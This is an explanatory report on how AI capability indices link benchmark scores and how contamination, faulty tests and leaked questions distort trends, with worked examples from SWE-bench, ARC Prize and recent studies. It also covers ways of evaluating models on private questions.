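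Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to search for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best reproduce those scores. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

No single benchmark can compare distant generations. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and a model like o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Suppose an old model has taken WinoGrande and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), a middle model has taken MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and a recent model has taken GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. The old and recent models share no benchmark, but each can be compared with the middle model, the old one on MMLU and the recent one on GPQA Diamond. The program uses all such chains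 at once. It receives no release dates, so it does not assume the rise in capability over time that it finds.

This approach also suits revised benchmarks. An analyst can enter the old and new versions of FrontierMath as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and the models that took both will link them. (The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, however, so it would still handle the wrong keys in the old version badly.)

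To validate the scale, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that both datasets contained and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The resulting formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

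The formula predicts about 180 minutes for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. That is between METR's old estimate of 138 minutes and its new estimate of 214 minutes, so the prediction is about as good as METR's measurements allow.

The high correlation is encouraging, but both measures rise steeply with release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate strongly across several years of models. A stricter test would check whether the index predicts which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

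Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data without any acceleration, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. In the real data, it found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. With such a high rate of false positives, the index would be weak evidence of an acceleration by itself, but growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor at around the same time.

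### Why past scores move

On the public scale, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other values can shift when new results arrive, even for models that haven't been retested, because the program estimates all the values together.

For example, suppose only weak models have taken a new benchmark and nearly all of them scored close to zero. Their scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty in such cases. If stronger models later do well on the benchmark, its estimated difficulty may fall, which would also lower the rating of a model that had been rated highly for solving a few of its problems.

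Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano a score of 138.8 at its high reasoning setting in an earlier table, and 141.1 in September 2026. The later table doesn't list the setting, so part of the 2.3-point increase may come from a different setting. If the increase came entirely from new data, it would equal about two months of progress at the rate Epoch estimates for the best models since September 2024, which is 14 points a year.

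Anyone who takes an older model's score from last year's table and a newer model's from today's is comparing scores from two versions of a test. They can avoid this by taking both scores from today's table, since each new table also includes recalculated scores for the old models.

The September table also shows how certain the estimates are:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
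| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores by definition, but their capabilities are still uncertain. If new data showed GPT-5 to be weaker than people thought, its score would stay at 150 and the scores of stronger models would go up instead.

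The intervals are narrow near the fixed models and wider further away. The 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is far larger than the uncertainty in either score. But Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, is less than a point behind Fable 5, and we can't tell from the index which is better.

### Is there one ability to measure?

A single scale makes sense only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank elsewhere.

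The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability would predict. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data which found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores. One is general capability. The other, called "Claudiness" in the analysis, is strength in coding combined with weakness in mathematics and vision.

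The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking of models and possibly the trend. If developers concentrate on coding while Epoch adds many coding benchmarks, its index will rise faster than it would with a balanced set. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight without adding any data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect their collection already leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help readers see where a model is strong.

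An older objection to scales of this kind comes from NAEP's founders, who planned to publish the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly instead of scores. One of them, the psychologist Lee Cronbach, said decades later that testers lose most of the information when they combine questions that mean different things. But he also admitted that the original scheme had "collapsed of its own weight". Nobody could make sense of hundreds of separate percentages, and every question that NAEP published could no longer be used for future comparisons. Similarly, a table of 40 AI benchmarks contains more information than one index, but it can't show a trend across models that took different tests.

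Even if there is a single ability, the unit of the scale depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, lists this kind of indeterminacy among NAEP's unresolved problems. Epoch intends a gain from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but a different curve could fit many of the scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another. Steady growth might look like acceleration or slowdown under the new curve, though the order of the models would hardly change, so claims about changes in the rate of progress depend on the assumed curve much more than rankings do.

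### Do the links hold over time?

Linking assumes that the anchor items stay equally hard for test-takers of the same ability. NAEP checks this for each question. In 1994 it found that 3 of the 195 reading questions in its long-term series no longer met this assumption, so it treated them as new questions and re-estimated their difficulty.

This check isn't possible with the Epoch Capabilities Index because it uses only the average score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks have no public item-level results, and they consider working with individual questions a promising next step. If a benchmark leaks and becomes easier for newer models, the improvement appears in the index as greater capability. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far those models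 are behind closed ones.

Several researchers now apply item response models to individual AI test questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that accepts probabilities as well as right-or-wrong answers, which would suit tests that run each item several times. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether the approach carries over when models take a benchmark in different languages. It may also fail to carry over between generations of models, because differences in training can make different questions hard for different models. An item then has no single difficulty that fits them all.

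Linking scores also requires enough overlap in the results, and Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Many scores come from developers, who may report only flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. According to an independent web page about *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built an internal version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. It uses the same method and much of the same public data, but its scores reportedly aren't comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones.

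Finally, errors accumulate along a chain of links. Haertel makes this point about NAEP's bridge studies, which often use much smaller samples than the regular tests. If each link has an independent standard error s, a chain of k links has a standard error of s × sqrt(k). With the 0.15 from the worked example, four links give 0.30, and a converted score of 50% could be anything from 36% to 64%. A bias in the same direction at every link grows faster, in proportion to k. If each of four links overstates newer models' scores by 0.2 on the log-odds scale, the total bias is 0.8, enough to turn a true 50% into 69%.

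Fitting all the benchmarks together, as Epoch does, reduces random error because many chains of comparisons connect the same two models. It doesn't remove a bias that most of the chains share, such as that caused by contamination of older public benchmarks.

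## How does a public test set lose its value over time?

A public test set can stop measuring progress even if its questions never change, because they have had more time to get into the training data of each new generation of models.

### How published items reach training data

The simplest route is a copy of the benchmark's own file, which contains the questions and the answer key. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they trained it on. One of its datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test questions and was reporting ZebraLogic scores. (It has since fixed the error.)

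Test items also spread outside the original file. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several routes, including blog posts, teaching materials, written-up solutions, and the question-and-answer collections that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that people copy new benchmarks into forums and derived datasets, and that a model can pick up items when a developer trains it on another model's output.

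Some benchmarks are built from material that was already public. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right continuation of a text, takes many of its items from the how-to site WikiHow. SWE-bench takes its tasks from the histories of public software projects. A developer can remove every copy of such a benchmark from the training data and still train on the answers, because they also appear in the original sources.

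Developers' efforts to select good training text can make matters worse. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, estimate that 1% of the questions in MMLU appear word for word in the training data of OLMo-1, and 24% in that of its successor OLMo-2. To find out why, they hid 35 benchmark items among 100,000 web documents and had several quality filters rank them all. The filter used for OLMo-2 put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that top 5% makes leaked items about 20 times as common in the data, without intending to. (The 24% includes some false matches, because a few MMLU questions are stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?")

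Paraphrases and near-duplicates are harder to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's general training text and all the data from its later training stages for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose or solve the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of their problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Many of these probably didn't come from the test sets, since lots of people have written a function that flattens a nested list. But developers now also use models to rephrase existing text into more training data, which creates many near-duplicates. All the filters that developers describe in their publications, applied together, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

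Developers also have little reason to try hard to remove benchmark items from their training data. Godey and colleagues decided not to remove them because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers might not have done so either.

### How contamination looks like progress

Suppose a model can solve a share p of the items by ability and has memorised the answers to a share c of them, spread evenly over easy and hard items. It gets the memorised items right, plus a share p of the rest:

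observed score = c + p(1 − c) = p + c(1 − p)

If two models can each solve half of a test's items without having memorised them, a model that has memorised none scores 50% and one that has memorised 20% of the items scores 60%. If the first is last year's model and the second is this year's, the trend line shows a ten-point gain that comes entirely from memorisation.

If both models had memorised 20% of the items, the comparison would be much less distorted. A rise in true accuracy from 50% to 60% would appear as a rise from 60% to 68%, understating the gain by two percentage points. Contamination exaggerates progress when it grows from one generation to the next, as it apparently did between OLMo-1 and OLMo-2.

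Memorised answers add the most points to weak models, because a strong model would have solved most of those items anyway. Memorising 20% of the items adds 16 points to a model with an ability of 20%, but only 2 points to one with an ability of 90%. Wrong answer keys have the opposite pattern and cost the strongest models most. Contamination can therefore bend a trend line as well as raise it. In this invented example, ability rises by ten points a year, and each year's model has memorised another 10% of the items:

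| Year | Ability | Memorised | Observed score | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 64% | 14 |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 76% | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 86% | 10 |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 94% | 8 |

A reader of the observed scores would conclude that progress is slowing down, although it is perfectly steady.

If we knew c, we could correct the scores by dividing the observed error rate by (1 − c). In year 2, for example, 24% divided by 0.8 gives the true error rate of 30%. But c is the share of items that the model remembers well enough to answer, which may be much smaller than the share that appears in the training data.

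### What controlled experiments found

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much exposure changes a score when a model can't work out the answer. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four values that could fill a gap in the code. An arbitrary record determined the correct value, so a model could only guess or remember it. Singh trained pairs of copies of two open models, giving each copy in a pair the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared how the two copies did on the same task.

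Each record came up 64 times in training, yet exposure raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. With p at 25%, the formula implies that the models had memorised 4% to 14% of the items they had seen. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain. On the database tasks, the effect was three times as large for Gemma 4 as for Mistral 7B, but on the Python tasks it was larger for Mistral, so no standard correction would suit every model.

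Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated one variant of Gaperon, their series of French-English models, by continuing its training on a mixture that included the test sets of the benchmarks they would use. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 52% to 65% and the 24-billion-parameter model from 52% to 80%, both still well below 100%. The smaller model needed a mixture in which 16% of the text came from tests to match the average score of Qwen2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size.

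This suggests that a few stray copies late in training can't account for much of a strong model's score. The same may not be true of copies seen early in training, since Godey and colleagues cite evidence that early exposure can lead to complete memorisation. They also found that the contaminated models did no worse on four benchmarks that weren't in the mixture, and up to 17 points better on one of them, a medical test. Testing these models on an unfamiliar benchmark would therefore not have revealed the contamination.

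Spiesberger and colleagues examined this kind of spillover more closely. They took MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on one half, using either exact copies or rewritten versions. Then they tested it on the original puzzles from both halves and, as a control, on another set of detective puzzles:

| Training on half of MuSR | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
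|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Most heavily rewritten versions | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |

The model improved as much on puzzles it had not seen as on those it had, but not on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at similar problems. The control is weak evidence, though, because the model's score on it was hardly better than the 24% expected from guessing.

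Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised scores, and one way of rewriting them lowered scores by more than 8 points. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but it also raised scores on HumanEval, the control, by 12, so the model may have learned some general programming skills.

In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed rewritten MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data, with four versions of each puzzle per 10,000 examples. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, scores on the unseen half of the puzzles were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. They chose this rate because they estimated that MBPP exercises occur naturally about that often. However, they found no naturally occurring MuSR puzzles in Olmo's data, and because they duplicated 125 puzzles at once, one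 training example in twenty was a MuSR puzzle. Such contamination can therefore raise scores by about ten points, but the usual effect is probably smaller.

### Models that write out the test

Some models reproduce test items without being asked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which were in the input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

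| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average, leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

Marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This correction goes too far, because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. On HumanEval, the correction cuts ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, but only 6 of the 164 problems (3.7%) had not leaked, and ERNIE solved all 6. On GSM8K, it solved about 86% of the items that had not leaked, compared with 91% of all items. Either ERNIE could have solved most of the items in these tests without memorising them, or it had memorised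 more items than such a strict match can detect. Its high scores are no longer good evidence of ability, but the corrected scores don't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests four models once, which can't show whether leaks are accelerating. A comparison of two successive models by Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work the paper describes and partly repeats, gives better evidence. They looked for cases in which an agent stated rules that appear only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 did so in 23% of its attempts, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, in none. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

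In the repeat, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the tests check, but harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges. Following a rule that the task contradicts is much harder to explain without exposure to the tests. If Kimi K3.1 scores higher than Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, some of the gain may come from that exposure.

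### Fresh twins of old tests

One way to measure how much exposure has raised a score is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the results. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GSM8K. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

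The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues asked the writers for the same mix of short and long solutions as in GSM8K, and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. Then they checked the result in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
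- Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Even so, these models hadn't merely learned answers by heart. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. (Reports of this study vary: Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a drop of up to 13%, but the current version of the paper gives 8%.)

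The scores of the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or that the models were good enough to solve the problems even if they hadn't been trained on them. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

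The formula supports them. If a model can solve 95% of the problems, memorising a fifth of the test adds just one point, and the standard error on 1,205 problems is 0.6 points. A small drop therefore shows that exposure had little left to add, not that the model never saw the test. The same exposure could add much more on a harder benchmark.

The Retro-Holdouts project built a similar twin for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

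### SWE-bench and its two defects

Contamination and faulty scoring can occur in the same benchmark and partly hide each other. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the test.

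OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it gives that function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

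The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. If no honest solution could pass those tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a record of 80.9% would be close to the maximum and we could infer little about the models from the slowdown.

Contamination, by contrast, raised the scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

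OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini recited one task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and might have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand.

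The two defects interact, because a model that remembers a solution can supply the very details that the description leaves out. If e is the share of tasks whose tests reject honest solutions, and a model passes every task it has memorised, then

observed score = c + (1 − c)(1 − e)p

With e at 16%, a model with an ability of 95% that has memorised nothing and a model with an ability of 85% that has memorised 30% of the tasks both score 80%, so a reader can't tell them apart from the score alone. Repairing the tests would raise the first model's score to 95%, which matches its ability, and the second's to about 90%, which is about 5 points above its ability.

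OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. The audit shows that leading models had seen some of the tasks and that this helped on a few, but it doesn't estimate how many points exposure added in total. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

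In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, this time because of faulty tasks. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. A separate review with five engineers per task classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

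Tests that are too strict lower scores, but others check so little that an incomplete solution passes, which can raise scores. The engineers considered weak tests the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did for 4.1%.

Weak tests alone can't explain the 80.3% score. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 66%, so at least 14 points came from broken tasks. Weak tests can account for at most 9 of those points. By the agents' count, at least 8 points came from broken tasks, and weak tests can account for at most 4. Models must have passed the remaining broken tasks in some other way, perhaps by guessing the missing details or remembering them. SWE-bench Pro may therefore have had a contamination problem, even though OpenAI abandoned it for a different reason.

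### How testers look for contamination

The most common way to find test questions in training data is to search for long sequences of words from the test. The filter for GPT-3 looked for matches of 13 words. Only someone with access to the training data can do this, and most developers don't publish theirs. The search also misses paraphrases, as the low removal rates for Olmo 3 show, and wrongly flags stock phrases.

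Outsiders can instead search the web for test items, or ask the model to complete an item with a part missing. Reddy M and Karmakar did both with the same 513 MMLU questions. The web search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, while the completion test flagged an average of 72.5% across six models. The first figure is uncertain because a question on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data. The second is probably far too high. The researchers hid one word of a question or one wrong answer option and compared the models' success with what random words would achieve, but a good reader can often fill in a missing word from context without having seen the text before.

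Letting a base model continue past its answer, as in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, largely avoids this problem because the input contains no part of the other items. The results can still mislead when items resemble each other. On WinoGrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, all four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of the test. The method also misses items that a model remembers well enough to answer but not to recite.

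A canary string is a unique random code that a benchmark's maker puts in the published files. Developers can then delete any document that contains the code, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords. But a person who copies a question into a forum usually doesn't copy the code, and the WikiHow pages and software projects that some benchmarks come from never had one. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions only as a model's internal representation of them, which other models could answer but not train on. So far this is a research proposal, and the questions would have to be translated into each model's own representation.

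Fresh twins measure the effect of contamination on scores, which is what you need for a trend line, but they can't detect an advantage that also raises scores on the twin. In the MuSR experiment, training on one half raised scores on both halves by more than 20 points, so comparing the halves would have shown no contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a different benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance.

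*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works reliably for every type of contamination, every level of access to the model and every stage of training. To measure a trend, though, a tester doesn't need to know exactly how contaminated each model is. Running the same check on the old and new models can reveal an increase even if the check misses many items, as the comparison of Kimi K3 and K3.1 did. A check that finds no increase is weaker evidence, because the newer model may have learned from paraphrases that the check can't detect.

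## How are test questions kept private, and how do they leak?

Checks for contamination miss a lot, so many benchmark owners try to prevent it by hiding part or all of the test from the people who train models. These are the main arrangements, from most to least open:

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, withheld answers | Everyone | The owner | No developer works out the answers and trains on them |
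| Public sample, hidden main set | Everyone sees the sample, few see the rest | Everyone for the sample, few for the rest | The sample resembles the hidden set |
| Semi-private set | The owner and the developers of tested models | The owner | Developers don't keep the questions |
| Private set on the tester's machines | The owner | The owner | The tester runs models properly and guards the questions |
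| Secure hardware | The owner | The owner | The chip makers and the software on the machine |
| Encrypted computation | The owner | The owner | The cryptography, and usually that both sides follow the protocol |

### Withholding the answers or most of the questions

Withholding only the answers gives the weakest protection, because anyone who can solve the questions can recreate the answer key. Still, web crawlers can't accidentally collect answers that nobody has published, and developers can't score their own models without first working out the answers. That work varies by test and shrinks as models improve, because a model that solves most of the questions can supply most of the key.

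Many owners instead publish a small sample and hide the rest, as with FrontierMath and its 12 public problems. Outsiders can see from the sample what the problems are like, and developers can check that their models handle the format. The sample can also help detect contamination, because a model that does much better on it than on the hidden problems may have trained on it. For this check, the owner has to know how the two sets compare in difficulty.

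### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize uses public, semi-private and private sets of tasks. Each task in its older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, is a puzzle in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The semi-private and private sets of ARC-AGI-2 have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks for its leaderboard of leading models, most of which run only on their developers' servers or those of a partner. It requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain any data. It also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for a task would send it to another company.

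ARC Prize chooses which models take the semi-private test, and it tests public models from sources it trusts. It requires commercial providers to have revenue of more than $10 million a month, because it expects a company with many paying customers to be under pressure to make its models generally useful instead of fitting them to one benchmark. Independent researchers can post unverified results on a separate leaderboard, and ARC Prize picks a few exceptional open-source entries to verify on the semi-private tasks.

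These rules limit how many companies receive the questions. If each provider had a 2% chance of letting them leak, the chance of at least one leak across ten providers would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year so that the leading models are tested on new tasks.

Very few people have access to the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses for its prize contest. Entrants upload their programs to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, which runs them without an internet connection. This keeps the questions on the machine but excludes models that are available only through the internet, so the best-protected set provides almost no information about the models that most people want to compare.

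ARC Prize also watches for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores. Models have had more chance to train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows as models improve, because memorised answers add few points to a model that could have solved most of the tasks anyway. A shrinking gap is therefore a useful warning only while scores stay well below the maximum.

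The public and semi-private sets also differ in difficulty, and the difference varies by version. For outside entries, ARC Prize accepts a gap between the two scores of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 limit is very loose for low scores, since a system that scores 8% on the semi-private games could score 23% on the public ones and still be within it.

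ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in OpenAI's test and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Exposure to the public games could explain the 5.5-point gap, but so could different settings or run-to-run variation.

### Hiding the questions from the model's owner

A tester can download a model with public weights and run the test on its own computers. With a closed model, the developer won't share the weights, and the tester doesn't want to share the questions. One solution is to give both to a third party that each side trusts. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that supports this arrangement and two others in which no person or company has to see both the model and the test.

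One of these uses secure hardware, also called an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. One side rents a machine whose chips encrypt everything in memory, using a key that exists only while the machine is running. The company that owns the machine can't read the memory.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software on the machine and signs it with a secret key that dates from its manufacture. The software is open source, so each side can build it independently and check that the fingerprint matches.
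3. If it does, the model's owner sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The machine runs only code that both sides have approved.
4. The machine sends out the overall scores and shuts down, which destroys the key.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. They can if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine.

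The other arrangement uses secure multi-party computation. The model's owner and the tester each keep their data on their own machines, which exchange scrambled messages to compute the result together without revealing anything else. Neither side has to trust a chip maker, but both have to know the model's architecture, and the most efficient systems assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly.

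Rajore and colleagues measured the cost of each method. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a test of 5,153 items, their figures imply:

| | Trusted third party | Secure hardware | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole test | 4.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 17.6 hours |
| Data transferred | 26 GB | 26 GB | 199,000 GB |

Running an evaluation on secure hardware takes about 1% longer than on an ordinary machine. Multi-party computation takes about 230 times as long and transfers 39 GB per question, which makes it impractical for an agent that works for hours on each task.

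Secure hardware has also progressed further in practice. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2 and public biology questions, so neither the model nor the questions were secret. In 2026 Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They believe this was the first test of its kind in which both the model and the questions were secret.

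The method still requires some trust. The lowest layers of software on the chips are not public, and a flaw in any layer could expose the data. The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the tester had to trust that the chip makers would not help Google read the prompts. The tester can't tell from the signed fingerprint whether the weights are the ones the public uses. Beers and Toner list a check against swapping models as a future feature, and they expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. For now, most tests of leading models depend on promises from the developers.

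### What a promise not to store or train covers

A closed model has to receive a question to answer it, so the company that runs the model can read the questions unless the tester uses secure hardware or multi-party computation. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it can have people or other models solve the questions.

In early tests, researchers often had no promise that the company wouldn't train on their questions. Rajore and colleagues cite a review which found that 42% of the papers it covered may have passed benchmark data to OpenAI through GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In total, researchers sent about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks under terms that allowed the company to use conversations to improve its models. We don't know how much of this data OpenAI trained on.

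A company that promises not to train on the test questions may still store them, and its staff may be able to read them. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the company may also use them to decide which of two versions of a model to release. It may also break the promise by accident, because someone who assembles training data years later may not recognise a stored question as part of a test.

A promise not to store the questions is stronger than a promise not to train on them, since a company can't later train on text it no longer has. But the tester can't verify that the company deleted everything, and Trask and colleagues warn that such systems can fail by accident. A single debugging log that kept the prompts would break the promise.

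Some developers won't make this promise for every model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the semi-private tasks for later models, but it left the trend line without a score for one of the strongest models of the year.

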